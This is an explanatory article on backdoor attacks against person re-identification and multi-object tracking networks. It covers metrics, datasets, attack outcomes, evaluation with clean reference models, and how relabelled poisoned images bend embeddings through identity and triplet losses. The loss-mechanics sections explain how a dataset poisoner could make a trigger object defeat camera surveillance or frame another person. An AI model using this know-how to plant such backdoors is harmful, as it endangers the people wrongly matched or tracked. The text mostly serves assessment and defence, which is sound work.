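# Backdoors in Person and Vehicle Re-Identification and in Joint Detection-and-Embedding Trackers

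## How re-identification works and what a backdoor is

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of deciding whether images taken by different cameras, or at different times, show the same person. Vehicle re-identification is the same task for cars and trucks. A typical user has one picture of a person and wants to find every other sighting of them in a camera network too large for people to watch. The task is hard because the same person looks different under different lighting, from behind, or half hidden by a pillar, while two strangers in dark jackets can look nearly identical.

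Re-identification grew out of multi-camera tracking. *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) traces the term to a 2005 tracking paper and dates the independent field to 2006, when another group matched people across three cameras by appearance alone, using a dataset of 44 people. Early systems compared hand-designed descriptions of colour and texture. Neural networks were first used in 2014 and now dominate. They need large labelled image collections, which developers often take from third parties. Someone who can alter part of such a collection may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger.

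### From a crop to an embedding

A detector finds the people in a frame, and the system crops each person's box and resizes it to a fixed shape. The re-ID network, often one first designed for image classification, such as ResNet-50, takes each crop rather than the whole frame as input. Its last layers pool the result into a single list of numbers, called the embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people farther apart, so the system can treat similar embeddings as the same identity.

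The network outputs a point in a high-dimensional space, not a name, and the system identifies a person or vehicle by which other images lie near that point. An attacker who can move the point at will can therefore change the identification without altering anything else.

Systems commonly compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), or by Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance ‖*a* − *b*‖. If the system first scales every vector to length one, both measures give the same ranking, as Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) point out for their own features in *Scalable Person Re-identification*. The squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so it decreases as the cosine increases. Without the scaling, Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, and the two rankings can differ.

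### Ranking a gallery and scoring the result

The query is the image searched for, and the gallery is the set of stored images. The system computes an embedding for every image, compares the query's embedding with that of each gallery image, and sorts the gallery from most to least similar to the query.

Suppose the query shows Ana, and the gallery holds five images from other cameras: two of Ana and one each of Ben, Carla and Deniz. With invented two-dimensional embeddings of length one, the ranking might look like this:

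| Position | Gallery image | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Correct images so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, camera 2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.91 | 0.43 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Ana, camera 5 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Carla | 0.26 | 1.22 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | Deniz | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2 of 5 |

Rank-k accuracy is the share of queries with at least one correct image among the first *k*. If *r<sub>q</sub>* is the position of the first correct image for query *q*, and there are |*Q*| queries, then

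rank-k = (1/|*Q*|) × (number of queries with *r<sub>q</sub>* ≤ *k*).

Rank-*k* accuracy is also called CMC@k, after the cumulative matching characteristic, the curve that plots this accuracy against *k*. Ana's query succeeds at rank 1, so it also succeeds at every higher *k*.

Mean average precision (mAP) depends on the positions of all the correct images. Precision at a position is the share of images up to and including that position that are correct. Average precision (AP) for one query is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the correct images. For Ana, AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The mAP is the mean of AP over all queries.

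Small changes to the list can affect the two measures differently. If Ben's picture moves to the top and Ana's first picture drops to second place, the query fails at rank 1, still succeeds at rank 5, and has an AP of (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. If Ana's second picture falls to the bottom of the original list instead, rank-1 accuracy does not change, but AP falls to 0.70. Zheng and colleagues brought mAP into re-ID in 2015 because rank-k accuracy depends only on the highest-ranked correct image, while a query in their dataset has 14.8 correct cross-camera images on average.

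Published scores also depend on the evaluation script. Some scripts compute AP by averaging the precision at each correct image with the precision one place before it, which gives 0.79 instead of 0.83 on Ana's list. *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020) notes that CMC has no agreed definition when a gallery holds several images of one identity. Scripts also differ in which images they exclude. Torchreid, an open-source re-ID library, follows the rule of the Market-1501 dataset (discussed below) and discards gallery images that show the query's identity from the query's own camera, because those would be easy matches, sometimes frames taken moments apart.

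The best models score high on clean images. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reported a best rank-1 accuracy of 96.2% and mAP of 91.6% on Market-1501, where human rank-1 accuracy was 93.5%. The figures were lower on the larger MSMT17, at 82.3% and 60.8%. Those results are six years old, but *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026) still ranks entrants by the same two metrics.

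### Why the network has never met the people it compares

Engineers commonly train a re-ID network as a classifier. They add a final layer with one output for each person in the training set (751 for Market-1501) and train the whole network to pick the right person. After training, they remove this layer and keep the embedding beneath it, because the people who walk past a deployed camera were not in the training set and have no output.

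This puts re-ID between image classification and general image search, as the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes. An image classifier is used on the same classes it was trained on, while a general image-search system may have no training classes at all. A re-ID system is trained on labelled people but used on a completely different set of people.

Re-identification is an open-set problem, meaning that the identities in use do not overlap with those in training. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, argue that this blocks the usual backdoor attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker ties the trigger to a chosen class, such as "stop sign". In re-ID, the classes are discarded with the final layer, and the person the attacker wants to impersonate was probably never in the training data. The argument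 seems right for impersonating a chosen person who was not in the training data. It is weaker for the easier goal of making someone unfindable, for which Sun and colleagues use five classification attacks as baselines.

"Open-set" has a second meaning in the re-ID literature. Ye and colleagues use it for searches in which the query person may not be in the gallery. Systems usually handle this with a threshold, as *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) describes. If even the closest gallery image is too far from the query, the system declares a new identity. Work on backdoors mostly uses "open-set" as Sun and colleagues do, to mean that the training and test identities are disjoint. The threshold still matters when judging a deployed system, because standard benchmarks assume that every query has a match, so their scores don't show how the threshold behaves.

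### Where the embeddings go

The simplest use is search across cameras, where an operator submits a picture and looks through a ranked list of matches. Multi-camera tracking makes the same comparison automatically to link a path that ends in one camera's view to one that begins in another's. Embeddings also help within a single video, where a tracker has to give each person a number and keep it through crowds and occlusions. Predicted motion alone often fails when someone disappears behind a bus for a few seconds. Deep SORT, an influential tracker, therefore runs a separate re-ID network on every detected box and compares the resulting embedding, by cosine distance, with those stored for each existing track. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) describes this method in detail. Other trackers, including JDE and FairMOT, produce boxes and embeddings from one network.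 Trackers act on these comparisons frame after frame without human review, whereas in search a person may check the ranked list before anything happens.

### The datasets that recur

Four datasets, all of pedestrians, come up again and again in this literature.

| Dataset | Identities | Images or video | Cameras | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | 32,668 boxes, plus 3,368 queries | 6 | Person and camera for each crop |
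| DukeMTMC-reID | 1,812 | 36,411 images | 8 | Person and camera for each crop |
| MSMT17 | 4,101 | 126,441 images | 15 | Person and camera for each crop |
| MOT17 | roughly 1,300 tracks | 14 short videos | one per video | Box and identity number in each frame |

Market-1501 comes from six cameras outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University. Zheng Lab's *Market-1501 Dataset* page lists 12,936 training images, 19,732 gallery images and 3,368 queries. The total of 36,036 images given in some papers includes the queries. The dataset has 751 people for training and 750 for testing, although the 2015 paper reverses these numbers. An automatic detector drew the gallery boxes, and the dataset's makers deliberately kept some of its mistakes. False detections stay in the ranking as "distractors" and can lower a model's score. Evaluation scripts skip "junk" boxes, which overlap a person only partly.

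DukeMTMC-reID has 702 people in training and 702 in testing. Another 408 serve as distractors, so some tables list 1,404 identities and others 1,812. MSMT17 is the largest of the re-ID sets and, by the 2020 figures above, the hardest of the three.

MOT17 contains 14 videos, half for training and half for testing, with roughly 290,000 boxes by Adžemović's count. Its labels follow each pedestrian through one video, so researchers can use it to test whether a tracker keeps the same ID number for each pedestrian, which they can't do with a set of separate crops, but not to test matching across cameras.

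### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning rates

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor as a hidden association that an attacker implants in a model during training. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a visible patch, a faint change spread over all the pixels, or an ordinary object such as a pair of glasses. In a re-ID network, a backdoor might stop a person carrying a certain bag from matching their own earlier pictures, or make them match somebody else's.

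The best-known way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and often changes their identity labels too (a "dirty-label" attack). A "clean-label" attack leaves the labels correct, which makes it harder to spot by looking through the data. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the labels through ordinary training. Attackers can also tamper with the weights of a finished model, or publish a pre-trained network whose backdoor survives when others fine-tune it. Inspecting every training image therefore does not rule out all backdoors.

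The poisoning rate ρ = |*I<sub>p</sub>*|/*N* is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, where *I<sub>p</sub>* is the set of poisoned images and *N* is the size of the training set. On Market-1501, a rate of 1% means about 129 images. The main experiments of Sun and colleagues use about 37.5%, which would be about 4,850 images. A rate that high is plausible for an attacker who publishes the dataset, but hardly for one who slips a few images into someone else's.

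The percentage can also mislead in the other direction, because re-ID datasets have many identities and few images of each. Market-1501 has about 17 training images per person, so an attacker could alter every training image of one person and the rate would be only 0.13%. Two attacks with the same rate can be very different if one alters images of a handful of people and the other alters images of hundreds.

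### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often invisibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker uses the model or a similar one to compute a perturbation that exploits an existing weakness, without interfering with training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness beforehand. The simplest kind of trigger can then go on any image or person without further computation, so someone could in principle activate the backdoor by carrying a particular bag past a camera.

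A backdoor differs from an adversarial perturbation in that the attacker has tampered with the model's training or weights. Whether the same pattern works on many images is a helpful first guide to telling them apart, but it does not settle every case. Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors that need a fresh trigger for each image, generated from that image and useless on any other. They also describe universal perturbations, which work across many images even though the attacker had no access to training.

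Someone who has a suspicious model and a suspected trigger can therefore run a control experiment. They can train a second network of the same design on data known to be clean, then show both networks the same triggered images. If only the suspect network fails, a backdoor is the more likely explanation. If both fail, the pattern may be an adversarial perturbation, or it may cover too much of the person. A large bag held across the chest, for example, hides clothing that any re-ID network needs, so it would lower even a clean model's score.

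## Stating the attack and measuring whether it succeeds

Comparing a suspect network with a clean one only helps if the assessor has already defined what counts as a successful attack. A re-ID system always returns a ranked list, and someone who looks for odd matches will find some. A usable statement of the attack specifies what the attacker could alter, what the trigger is, who carries it, and which images must rise or fall in the list. One might read: "Someone who supplied 5% of the training images, with their labels, has altered the network's behavior so that a picture of a person carrying a purple shoulder bag no longer retrieves pictures of that person without the bag among the first ten results."

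### What the attacker controls

An attacker who contributes to a dataset may control the images, the identity labels, or both. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) also lists other possible sources of a backdoor: outside firms that run the training, pretrained models from third parties, and a malicious member of the development team.

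Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, assume that the attacker has the data, the labels and the whole training procedure, as a company selling trained networks would. They attack face verification, which decides whether two pictures show the same face. Much of the evidence on open-set backdoors comes from face recognition because face systems, like re-identification systems, have to compare people who were not in the training data.

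Control of the released weights can be enough to install a backdoor. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) does this by applying a linear transformation to the last layer of a trained face-recognition network, with no further training. The face of a chosen person activates the backdoor, so testing the network with possible trigger objects, such as hats and bags, would not reveal it. For ten celebrities, the altered network failed to match two pictures of the same person 97.02% to 98.31% of the time, while its accuracy on everyone else barely changed.

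Some attackers control only the gallery. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which an insider registers their own face while wearing a printed patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch matches that entry. The paper calls this a backdoor, but nobody has tampered with the network, so it falls outside the definition used here and retraining on clean data would not remove it. Gallery access is probably easier in re-ID than in face recognition, because where a camera network stores images of everyone who walks past, an attacker can add a triggered picture by walking past with the bag.

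The access an attacker has during training can differ from the access they have later. In *DiffPhysBA*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who edits training images digitally but can afterwards only carry a real object in front of the camera. The invisible trigger in Sun and colleagues (2022) is a faint change to the pixels, so the attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it, which requires access to the video system. A statement of the attack should make clear which kind of access the attacker has after training.

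### Three outcomes, written as conditions on a ranking

Let *q* be a query image of person *y*, and *T*(*q*) the same image with the trigger added. When the system searches with *T*(*q*), rank(*T*(*q*), *g*) is the position of gallery image *g* in the results. *K* is the number of top results that count, often ten.

- Evasion: rank(*T*(*q*), *g*) > *K* for every clean gallery image *g* of *y*.
- Trigger-to-clean impersonation of a target *t*: rank(*T*(*q*), *g*) ≤ *K* for at least one clean gallery image *g* of *t*.
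- Trigger-to-trigger matching: rank(*T*(*q*), *T*(*g*)) ≤ *K* for at least one gallery image *T*(*g*) that shows a different person with the trigger.

Suppose Ana carries the trigger bag in the query, Ben is the attacker's target, and the gallery holds one picture each of five people, of whom only Carla has the bag. With *K* = 2, each outcome can happen alone:

| Position | Normal result | Evasion only | Trigger-to-clean only | Trigger-to-trigger only |
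|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Deniz | Ben | Carla with bag |
| 2 | Deniz | Eva | Ana | Ana |
| 3 | Eva | Ana | Deniz | Deniz |
| 4 | Ben | Ben | Eva | Ben |
| 5 | Carla with bag | Carla with bag | Carla with bag | Eva |

Impersonation without evasion also occurs in reported results. In one *DiffPhysBA* test on computer-generated pedestrians, the target appeared in the top ten for 56.01% of triggered queries and the true person for 86.34%. These figures add up to 142.35%, so both people were on the list for at least 42% of the queries, and an operator could still have picked the right one.

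The outcomes do different kinds of harm. Zehavi and colleagues distinguish an anonymity attack, which hides a person from a watch-list search, from an unlinkability attack, which prevents a system from linking two sightings of someone unknown. Evasion can serve both purposes. Trigger-to-clean impersonation lets the wearer pass as someone who has never touched the trigger, and that person may be blamed for what the wearer does. Trigger-to-trigger matching makes the system treat everyone who carries the trigger object as the same person, so an accomplice with the same bag elsewhere could give the wearer a false alibi.

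The definition of evasion above compares a triggered query with clean pictures, but someone who carries the bag everywhere will have the trigger in every camera's pictures. If the backdoor maps all triggered images to roughly the same place in the embedding space, those pictures will match one another. The person would then stop matching their earlier clean pictures but remain easy to follow for as long as they carry the bag. This is an inference from the geometry, not a measured result, but it is a reason to also test triggered pictures of the same person against each other.

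Success with the trigger in the query image doesn't guarantee success with the trigger in a gallery image, because ranks can differ even when the distance is the same in both directions. For example, Ben may be Ana's nearest neighbour while several other people are closer to Ben than Ana is.

Systems that use a threshold need the same conditions stated as distances. Unnervik and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson, using a backdoored face network and a threshold of 0.25. The picture of Lee with the trigger is 0.19 from Atkinson's picture and 0.87 from Lee's own ordinary picture, so Lee passes as Atkinson and no longer as himself. Without the trigger, those distances are 1.32 and 0.09.

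Guo and colleagues aim to create a "master key", a face that the network accepts as a match for anybody, including people who register after the attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports a success rate above 90% with a poisoning ratio of 1%, meaning 1% of the training pairs. The attack's goal makes sense only when a threshold decides what counts as a match, because a top-ten list cannot include everybody. A plain distance threshold is still an obstacle, because if one point lies within distance τ of everybody's embedding, any two people's embeddings lie within 2τ of each other by the triangle inequality. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem because their network compares the two faces with extra trained layers. Most re-ID systems compare embeddings with a fixed formula, so the master key should not carry over to them unchanged.

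### Targets that did not exist during training

Research on image classifiers has two standard scenarios, and Sun and colleagues give formulas for both in their 2022 paper. Let *f*′ be the backdoored classifier. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image gets the same chosen class *c*:

*f*′(*T*(*x*)) = *c* for every image *x*.

In an all-to-all attack, the output depends on the true class. It is usually the next class, so an image of class *y* is classified as (*y* + 1) mod *C*, where *C* is the number of classes.

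Neither formula applies to a deployed re-ID network, which no longer has a classification layer. Open-set work uses the same terms with different meanings. Unnervik and colleagues use "all-to-one" to mean that anyone with the trigger gets an embedding close to one victim's, and "one-to-one" to mean that only a particular impostor does. In both cases the attacker picks the victim before training. That could work against a re-ID system whose training data included the people it later watches, such as a company's own staff.

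To cover everyone else, Sun and colleagues define an all-to-unknown attack. The attacker chooses a target *t* after training, and *t* may be someone the network has never seen. The trigger function now takes two inputs, *T*(*x*, *t*), because the trigger has to carry information about the target, which the attacker extracts from a reference picture. A fixed object such as the purple bag can't point to Ben on Monday and Carla on Tuesday unless the attacker also arranges for the gallery to contain a picture of that day's target with the bag. The formal condition for the attack is trigger-to-trigger, meaning that the gallery images that should rise into the top *K* carry the same trigger as the query. Matching the target's ordinary pictures is a separate claim and needs its own test.

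### Benign accuracy and attack success rate

Benign accuracy (BA) is how often the model is right on inputs without a trigger. Both papers by Sun and colleagues count a clean query as right if at least one correct image appears in the top ten, so their BA is rank-10 accuracy. This standard is lenient because a poisoned model could push many correct matches from first place to eighth without lowering its BA. An assessor should therefore also look at rank-1 accuracy and mAP on clean images.

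Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's stated outcome, so each outcome has its own ASR. For evasion, it is 100% minus the rank-10 accuracy on triggered queries. For impersonation, it is the share of triggered queries with the target in the top ten results. A stricter version also requires the true person to be absent from the top ten.

Attack success rates from other fields may measure something different. In its face verification tests, *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) counts the pairs of images that the network wrongly accepts as the target. A rate per pair is harder to raise than a rate per query. If each of a target's 15 gallery pictures had an independent 5% chance of a false match, 54% of queries would produce at least one false match.

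### The test grid

The trigger can be present or absent in the query and in the gallery, which gives four combinations. The assessor can run each combination on a clean reference model and on the suspect model, for a total of eight measurements.

| Query | Gallery | What the clean model's result measures | What the suspect's result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal accuracy of this design | BA |
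| Triggered | Clean | Accuracy lost because the object hides clothing; accidental hits on the target | Evasion; trigger-to-clean impersonation |
| Clean | Triggered | The same effects, with the object in the stored pictures | Whether an old photograph still finds the wearer |
| Triggered | Triggered | Matches caused by the shared object alone | Trigger-to-trigger matching |

The people, cameras and evaluation script should be the same throughout. The result for each row is the suspect model's rate minus the clean model's rate. If the suspect model already does much worse than the clean model in the first row, it may just be a poor model, and differences in the other rows become hard to interpret.

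The second row can change how a published result is read. On the real-world test pictures in *DiffPhysBA*, a poisoned model of a design called AGW had a rank-10 accuracy of 6.40%, which looks like 94% evasion. But the clean AGW model had an accuracy of only 15.25% on the same test. It had been trained on pictures from other cameras and missed most people even without an attack, so poisoning accounts for about nine percentage points. The same comparison cannot be made for impersonation because the paper gives no ASR for clean models. Assessors can reduce this problem by counting evasion only among people whom the same model finds when they are not carrying the bag.

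Comparison with the clean model matters even more for the fourth row. A re-ID network is supposed to use clothing and belongings, so it may match two strangers with the same bright bag when it is working as designed. The error analysis in *HashReID* (2023) shows wrong matches between people in similar poses with similar clothes and accessories, such as a backpack. *Leveraging Ensembles and Self-Supervised Learning for Fully-Unsupervised Person Re-Identification* (2022) shows comparable errors on DukeMTMC-reID, which was filmed on a campus in winter, when many people wore similar dark clothes. These examples don't show how often a particular bag causes a false match.

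The effect can be large in face recognition. Chen and colleagues tested six untampered face networks, which matched ordinary faces of different people at most 1.53% of the time. When both people wore a patch optimised to make them match, the rate reached 100% on the network used to design the patch and ranged from about 52% to nearly 100% on the other five. An ordinary bag would probably have a much smaller effect, but even blanking out the eyes and nose in both pictures raised strangers' similarity scores considerably. A high trigger-to-trigger rate on a suspect model is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until the assessor has measured the same rate on a clean model.

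To help identify the cause, the same people can repeat the test with a control bag of similar size in another colour. If the suspect model fails only with the purple bag, and the clean model fails with neither, a backdoor becomes much more likely.

A clean result applies only to the trigger that the assessor tested. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes networks whose backdoor needs two objects at once. The attack worked 99.95% of the time with both objects present and 1.2% of the time with only one. An assessor who tested the objects one at a time would have judged those networks clean.

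### How often a target appears by chance

Some targets reach the top ten by luck. If the ranking were random, a target with *m* pictures in a gallery of *N* would appear at least once in the top *K* with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The chance level is 0.8% for 15 pictures in Market-1501's gallery of 19,732. It is much higher in small test sets, which helps the attacker. The real-world test set in *DiffPhysBA* has 2,478 images of 141 people, or between 17 and 18 each on average, and a gallery of only those images would give a chance level of about 7%.

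For trigger-to-trigger matching, the chance level depends on how much of the gallery carries the trigger. If half the images show other people with the bag, a random top ten contains at least one of them 99.9% of the time, so a reported ASR of 99% would be no better than chance. The attack statement should specify either a particular target or a small, realistic share of triggered images.

Real rankings aren't random, so a target who resembles the wearer will appear far more often than the formula predicts. The clean model's hit rate for the same wearer and target is the better baseline. The formula is useful mainly for spotting a test that is too easy.

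### How much a measured rate can tell

A success rate from a small test is a rough estimate. For *s* successes in *n* independent trials, with *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Chen and colleagues tested printed patches on commercial face recognition services, with 25 trials for each. One service accepted the impostor in 24 trials, or 96% (confidence interval 80% to 99%). Another accepted the impostor in 4, or 16% (6% to 35%). The two services clearly differ, but 25 trials are too few to tell whether the second accepts an impostor one time in three or one time in fifteen.

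An attack that fails in every trial may still have a nonzero success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*. After 25 failures in a row, the attack could still work up to about 12% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

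These formulas assume independent trials, but pictures of the same person are not independent. Chen and colleagues' 25 trials came from five people who each wore five patches. In the *DiffPhysBA* test set, zero successes in 2,478 images would suggest an upper bound of 0.12% on the success rate, but if all pictures of one person tended to succeed or fail together, the effective sample would be 141 people and the bound 2.1%. An assessor with limited time learns more by testing new volunteers than by adding frames of the same ones.

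Results also vary between training runs. When Unnervik and colleagues trained many face networks with the same small trigger, the mean ASR was 39.35% with a standard deviation of 43.16 points, so some networks learned the backdoor well and others hardly at all. Clean networks vary between runs too, so one clean reference is weak evidence. Three or four would show how much clean models can differ on the same bag.

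Assessors who don't know the trigger will try many objects, and some will look suspicious by chance. With 20 harmless objects and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Assessors can address this by writing down the outcome a suspicious object should produce, then repeating the test on people who weren't in the first round.

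## How poisoned training images bend an embedding

A poisoned picture affects the network through the loss, a number that grows as the network's output differs more from the training labels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so an attacker who changes the pictures or labels can change the embedding without touching the training code. Re-ID networks usually combine two losses, one based on how well the network identifies the person in a picture and the other on the distances between the embeddings of different pictures. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) still describes this combination as general practice, and *BagDINO* (2026) uses it to re-identify luggage.

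### The identity loss

The identity loss is the one used to train the network as a classifier. The final layer holds one vector *w<sub>i</sub>* for each of the *N* people in the training set. It scores an embedding *f* against each vector, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*w<sub>i</sub>*·*f*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*w<sub>j</sub>*·*f*).

For an image with the label *y*, the cross-entropy loss is *L*<sub>ID</sub> = −log *p<sub>y</sub>*. FairMOT also trains its embeddings with this kind of loss, alongside its detection losses.

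Suppose Ana and Ben are both in the training set, and the attacker adds a purple bag to a picture of Ana and relabels it as Ben. The network currently gives Ana a probability of 0.90 and Ben 0.02. With the right label the loss would be 0.11, but with the false one it is 3.91. To reduce it, training moves the embedding in the direction

*w*<sub>Ben</sub> − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>* = 0.98*w*<sub>Ben</sub> − 0.90*w*<sub>Ana</sub> − (a small contribution from everyone else).

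The picture moves towards Ben's vector and away from Ana's in the same step.

Many re-ID systems use label smoothing to keep the network from overfitting to the people in the training set. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019) takes a tenth of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all identities. In the example, this lowers Ben's coefficient from 0.98 to 0.88 and barely changes Ana's, so label smoothing is unlikely to prevent a backdoor.

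### The triplet loss on one relabelled picture

The triplet loss compares three pictures: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* with the same label, and a negative *n* with a different label. If *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a margin, then

*L*<sub>tri</sub> = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*).

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.3.

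Let the anchor be Ana's picture with the bag. It lies 0.4 from another picture of Ana and 1.2 from a picture of Ben. With the correct label, Ana's other picture is the positive and the loss is max(0, 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.3) = 0, so training has nothing to correct. After the attacker relabels the picture as Ben, the two comparison pictures exchange roles, and the loss is

1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Training moves the anchor against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For Euclidean distance, the anchor therefore moves along *u<sub>p</sub>* − *u<sub>n</sub>*, where *u<sub>p</sub>* and *u<sub>n</sub>* are arrows of length one from the anchor towards the positive and the negative. The pull towards Ben and the push away from Ana are equally strong, however far away each of them is. They cancel only if both pictures lie in exactly the same direction from the anchor.

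For example, if the anchor is at (0, 0), Ben's picture at (1.2, 0) and Ana's other picture at (0, −0.4), a step of 0.1 along each arrow moves the anchor to (0.1, 0.1). The anchor is then 1.10 from Ben's picture and 0.51 from Ana's, and the loss falls from 1.1 to 0.89.

Training can't move one picture's embedding in isolation, because every picture passes through the same weights. Ana's clean pictures keep their correct label, so the losses still hold them together. The network can keep them together and still move the relabelled pictures toward Ben's by responding to the bag, which only the relabelled pictures contain. This response is the backdoor, and an ordinary training run can produce it. If enough different people carry the bag under Ben's label, the bag is also a more reliable cue than anything about Ana's appearance.

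The triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, as Luo and colleagues point out, so 0.3 and 0.5 give the same loss as 1.3 and 1.5. Ana's triggered picture therefore doesn't have to end up among Ben's. It could stop 0.7 from Ben's and 1.0 from her own, and this triplet would have no further effect. She would then be hard to find, but someone else might well be closer to her than Ben is. The triplet loss alone thus seems better suited to evasion than to impersonation.

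The identity loss mainly shapes angles and the triplet loss mainly shapes distances, so the two can conflict. Luo and colleagues separate the two losses with a normalisation layer. They apply the triplet loss to the embedding before the layer and the identity loss to the embedding after it, and their system uses the later embedding for matching. Anyone inspecting a suspect network should measure the embedding that the deployed system compares, because the trigger may have moved one embedding further than the other.

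### What a batch does to a poisoned picture

Networks train on small batches of pictures. A batch for the triplet loss must contain several pictures of the same person, so the training code first draws *P* people and then *K* pictures of each. Luo and colleagues use 16 people and four pictures, or 64 in all. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, introduced the "batch-hard" rule for choosing triplets from such a batch. Each picture serves once as the anchor, with the farthest picture of the same label as its positive and the nearest picture of another label as its negative:

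*L*<sub>BH</sub> = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> max(0, *m* + max<sub>*p*</sub> *d*(*a*, *p*) − min<sub>*n*</sub> *d*(*a*, *n*)).

This rule can give one relabelled picture a lot of influence. Suppose a batch contains three clean pictures of Ben and the relabelled picture of Ana. The relabelled picture is probably the farthest positive for all three clean ones, and it is an anchor itself, so it affects four of the 64 terms. If Ana's clean pictures are in the batch as well, it is probably their nearest negative, which brings the total to eight terms.

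On Market-1501, however, a batch that contains Ben has only a 15 in 750, or 2%, chance of also containing Ana. In the other batches, the triplet loss pushes the triggered picture away from whichever other person in the batch is nearest. But the identity loss pushes it away from Ana every time, because the final layer always has an output for her.

Hermans and colleagues warn that searching the whole dataset for the hardest triplets would select outliers too often and keep the network from learning normal associations. This is partly why they take the hardest cases within a small batch instead. A mislabelled picture is such an outlier, so a more aggressive search would probably give poisoned pictures more weight. It might also lower benign accuracy, which would make the attack easier to notice.

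### When the target is not in the gallery

The attacker in this example has tied the bag to Ben, a person in the training set, but the gallery of the deployed system contains only other people. Suppose Carla, who was not in the training set, walks past a camera with the bag. The backdoor should move her embedding to the region where Ben's training pictures lay. She would then no longer match her own earlier pictures, but she would match other people with the bag, because the backdoor moves their embeddings to the same region. The losses therefore suggest that evasion and trigger-to-trigger matching are more likely than impersonation of a chosen person, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

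However, a system that returns a ranked list always puts somebody first, so Carla will appear to match whoever in the gallery looks most like Ben. The attacker doesn't choose that person and may not know who it is. A system with a threshold may return no match.

The re-ID literature offers only a weak test of this inference. Sun and colleagues scored the five classification attacks in their 2022 paper for evasion only, because those attacks cannot target an identity outside the training set. That is consistent with the inference but doesn't confirm it, because nobody checked whether the triggered queries kept retrieving the same person.

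Speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same voice, gives a better test. Like re-ID, it compares embeddings of people who were not in the training data. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 5,994 speakers and used 20 clicking sounds, such as pen or computer mouse clicks, as triggers. They tied each click to one training speaker by relabelling a fifth of the recordings from 250 other speakers. When the network classified recordings by training speaker, the clicks produced the intended speaker 75.40% of the time on average.

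Fortier and colleagues then used the same poisoned network to try to impersonate people it had not been trained on. For each of the 20 targets, they picked the most similar voice among 1,211 new speakers, with cosine similarities from 0.33 to 0.73. Most success rates were below 20%. The rates from the two tests are not strictly comparable, because the first test counts a classifier's choices and the second counts scores above a threshold, but we would expect a drop of this size if the inference is right.

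In the same experiments, Fortier and colleagues trained another network after choosing the 20 closest pairs of training and new speakers, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98. Several attacks on pairs above 0.80 succeeded more than 90% of the time, though others failed. Such close pairs are rare, since most new speakers had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their nearest training speaker. An attacker on a re-ID system would likewise need a training identity who resembles the intended victim, and would have to know who the victim is before poisoning the data. Because re-ID relies heavily on clothing, the resemblance might disappear when the victim changes clothes.

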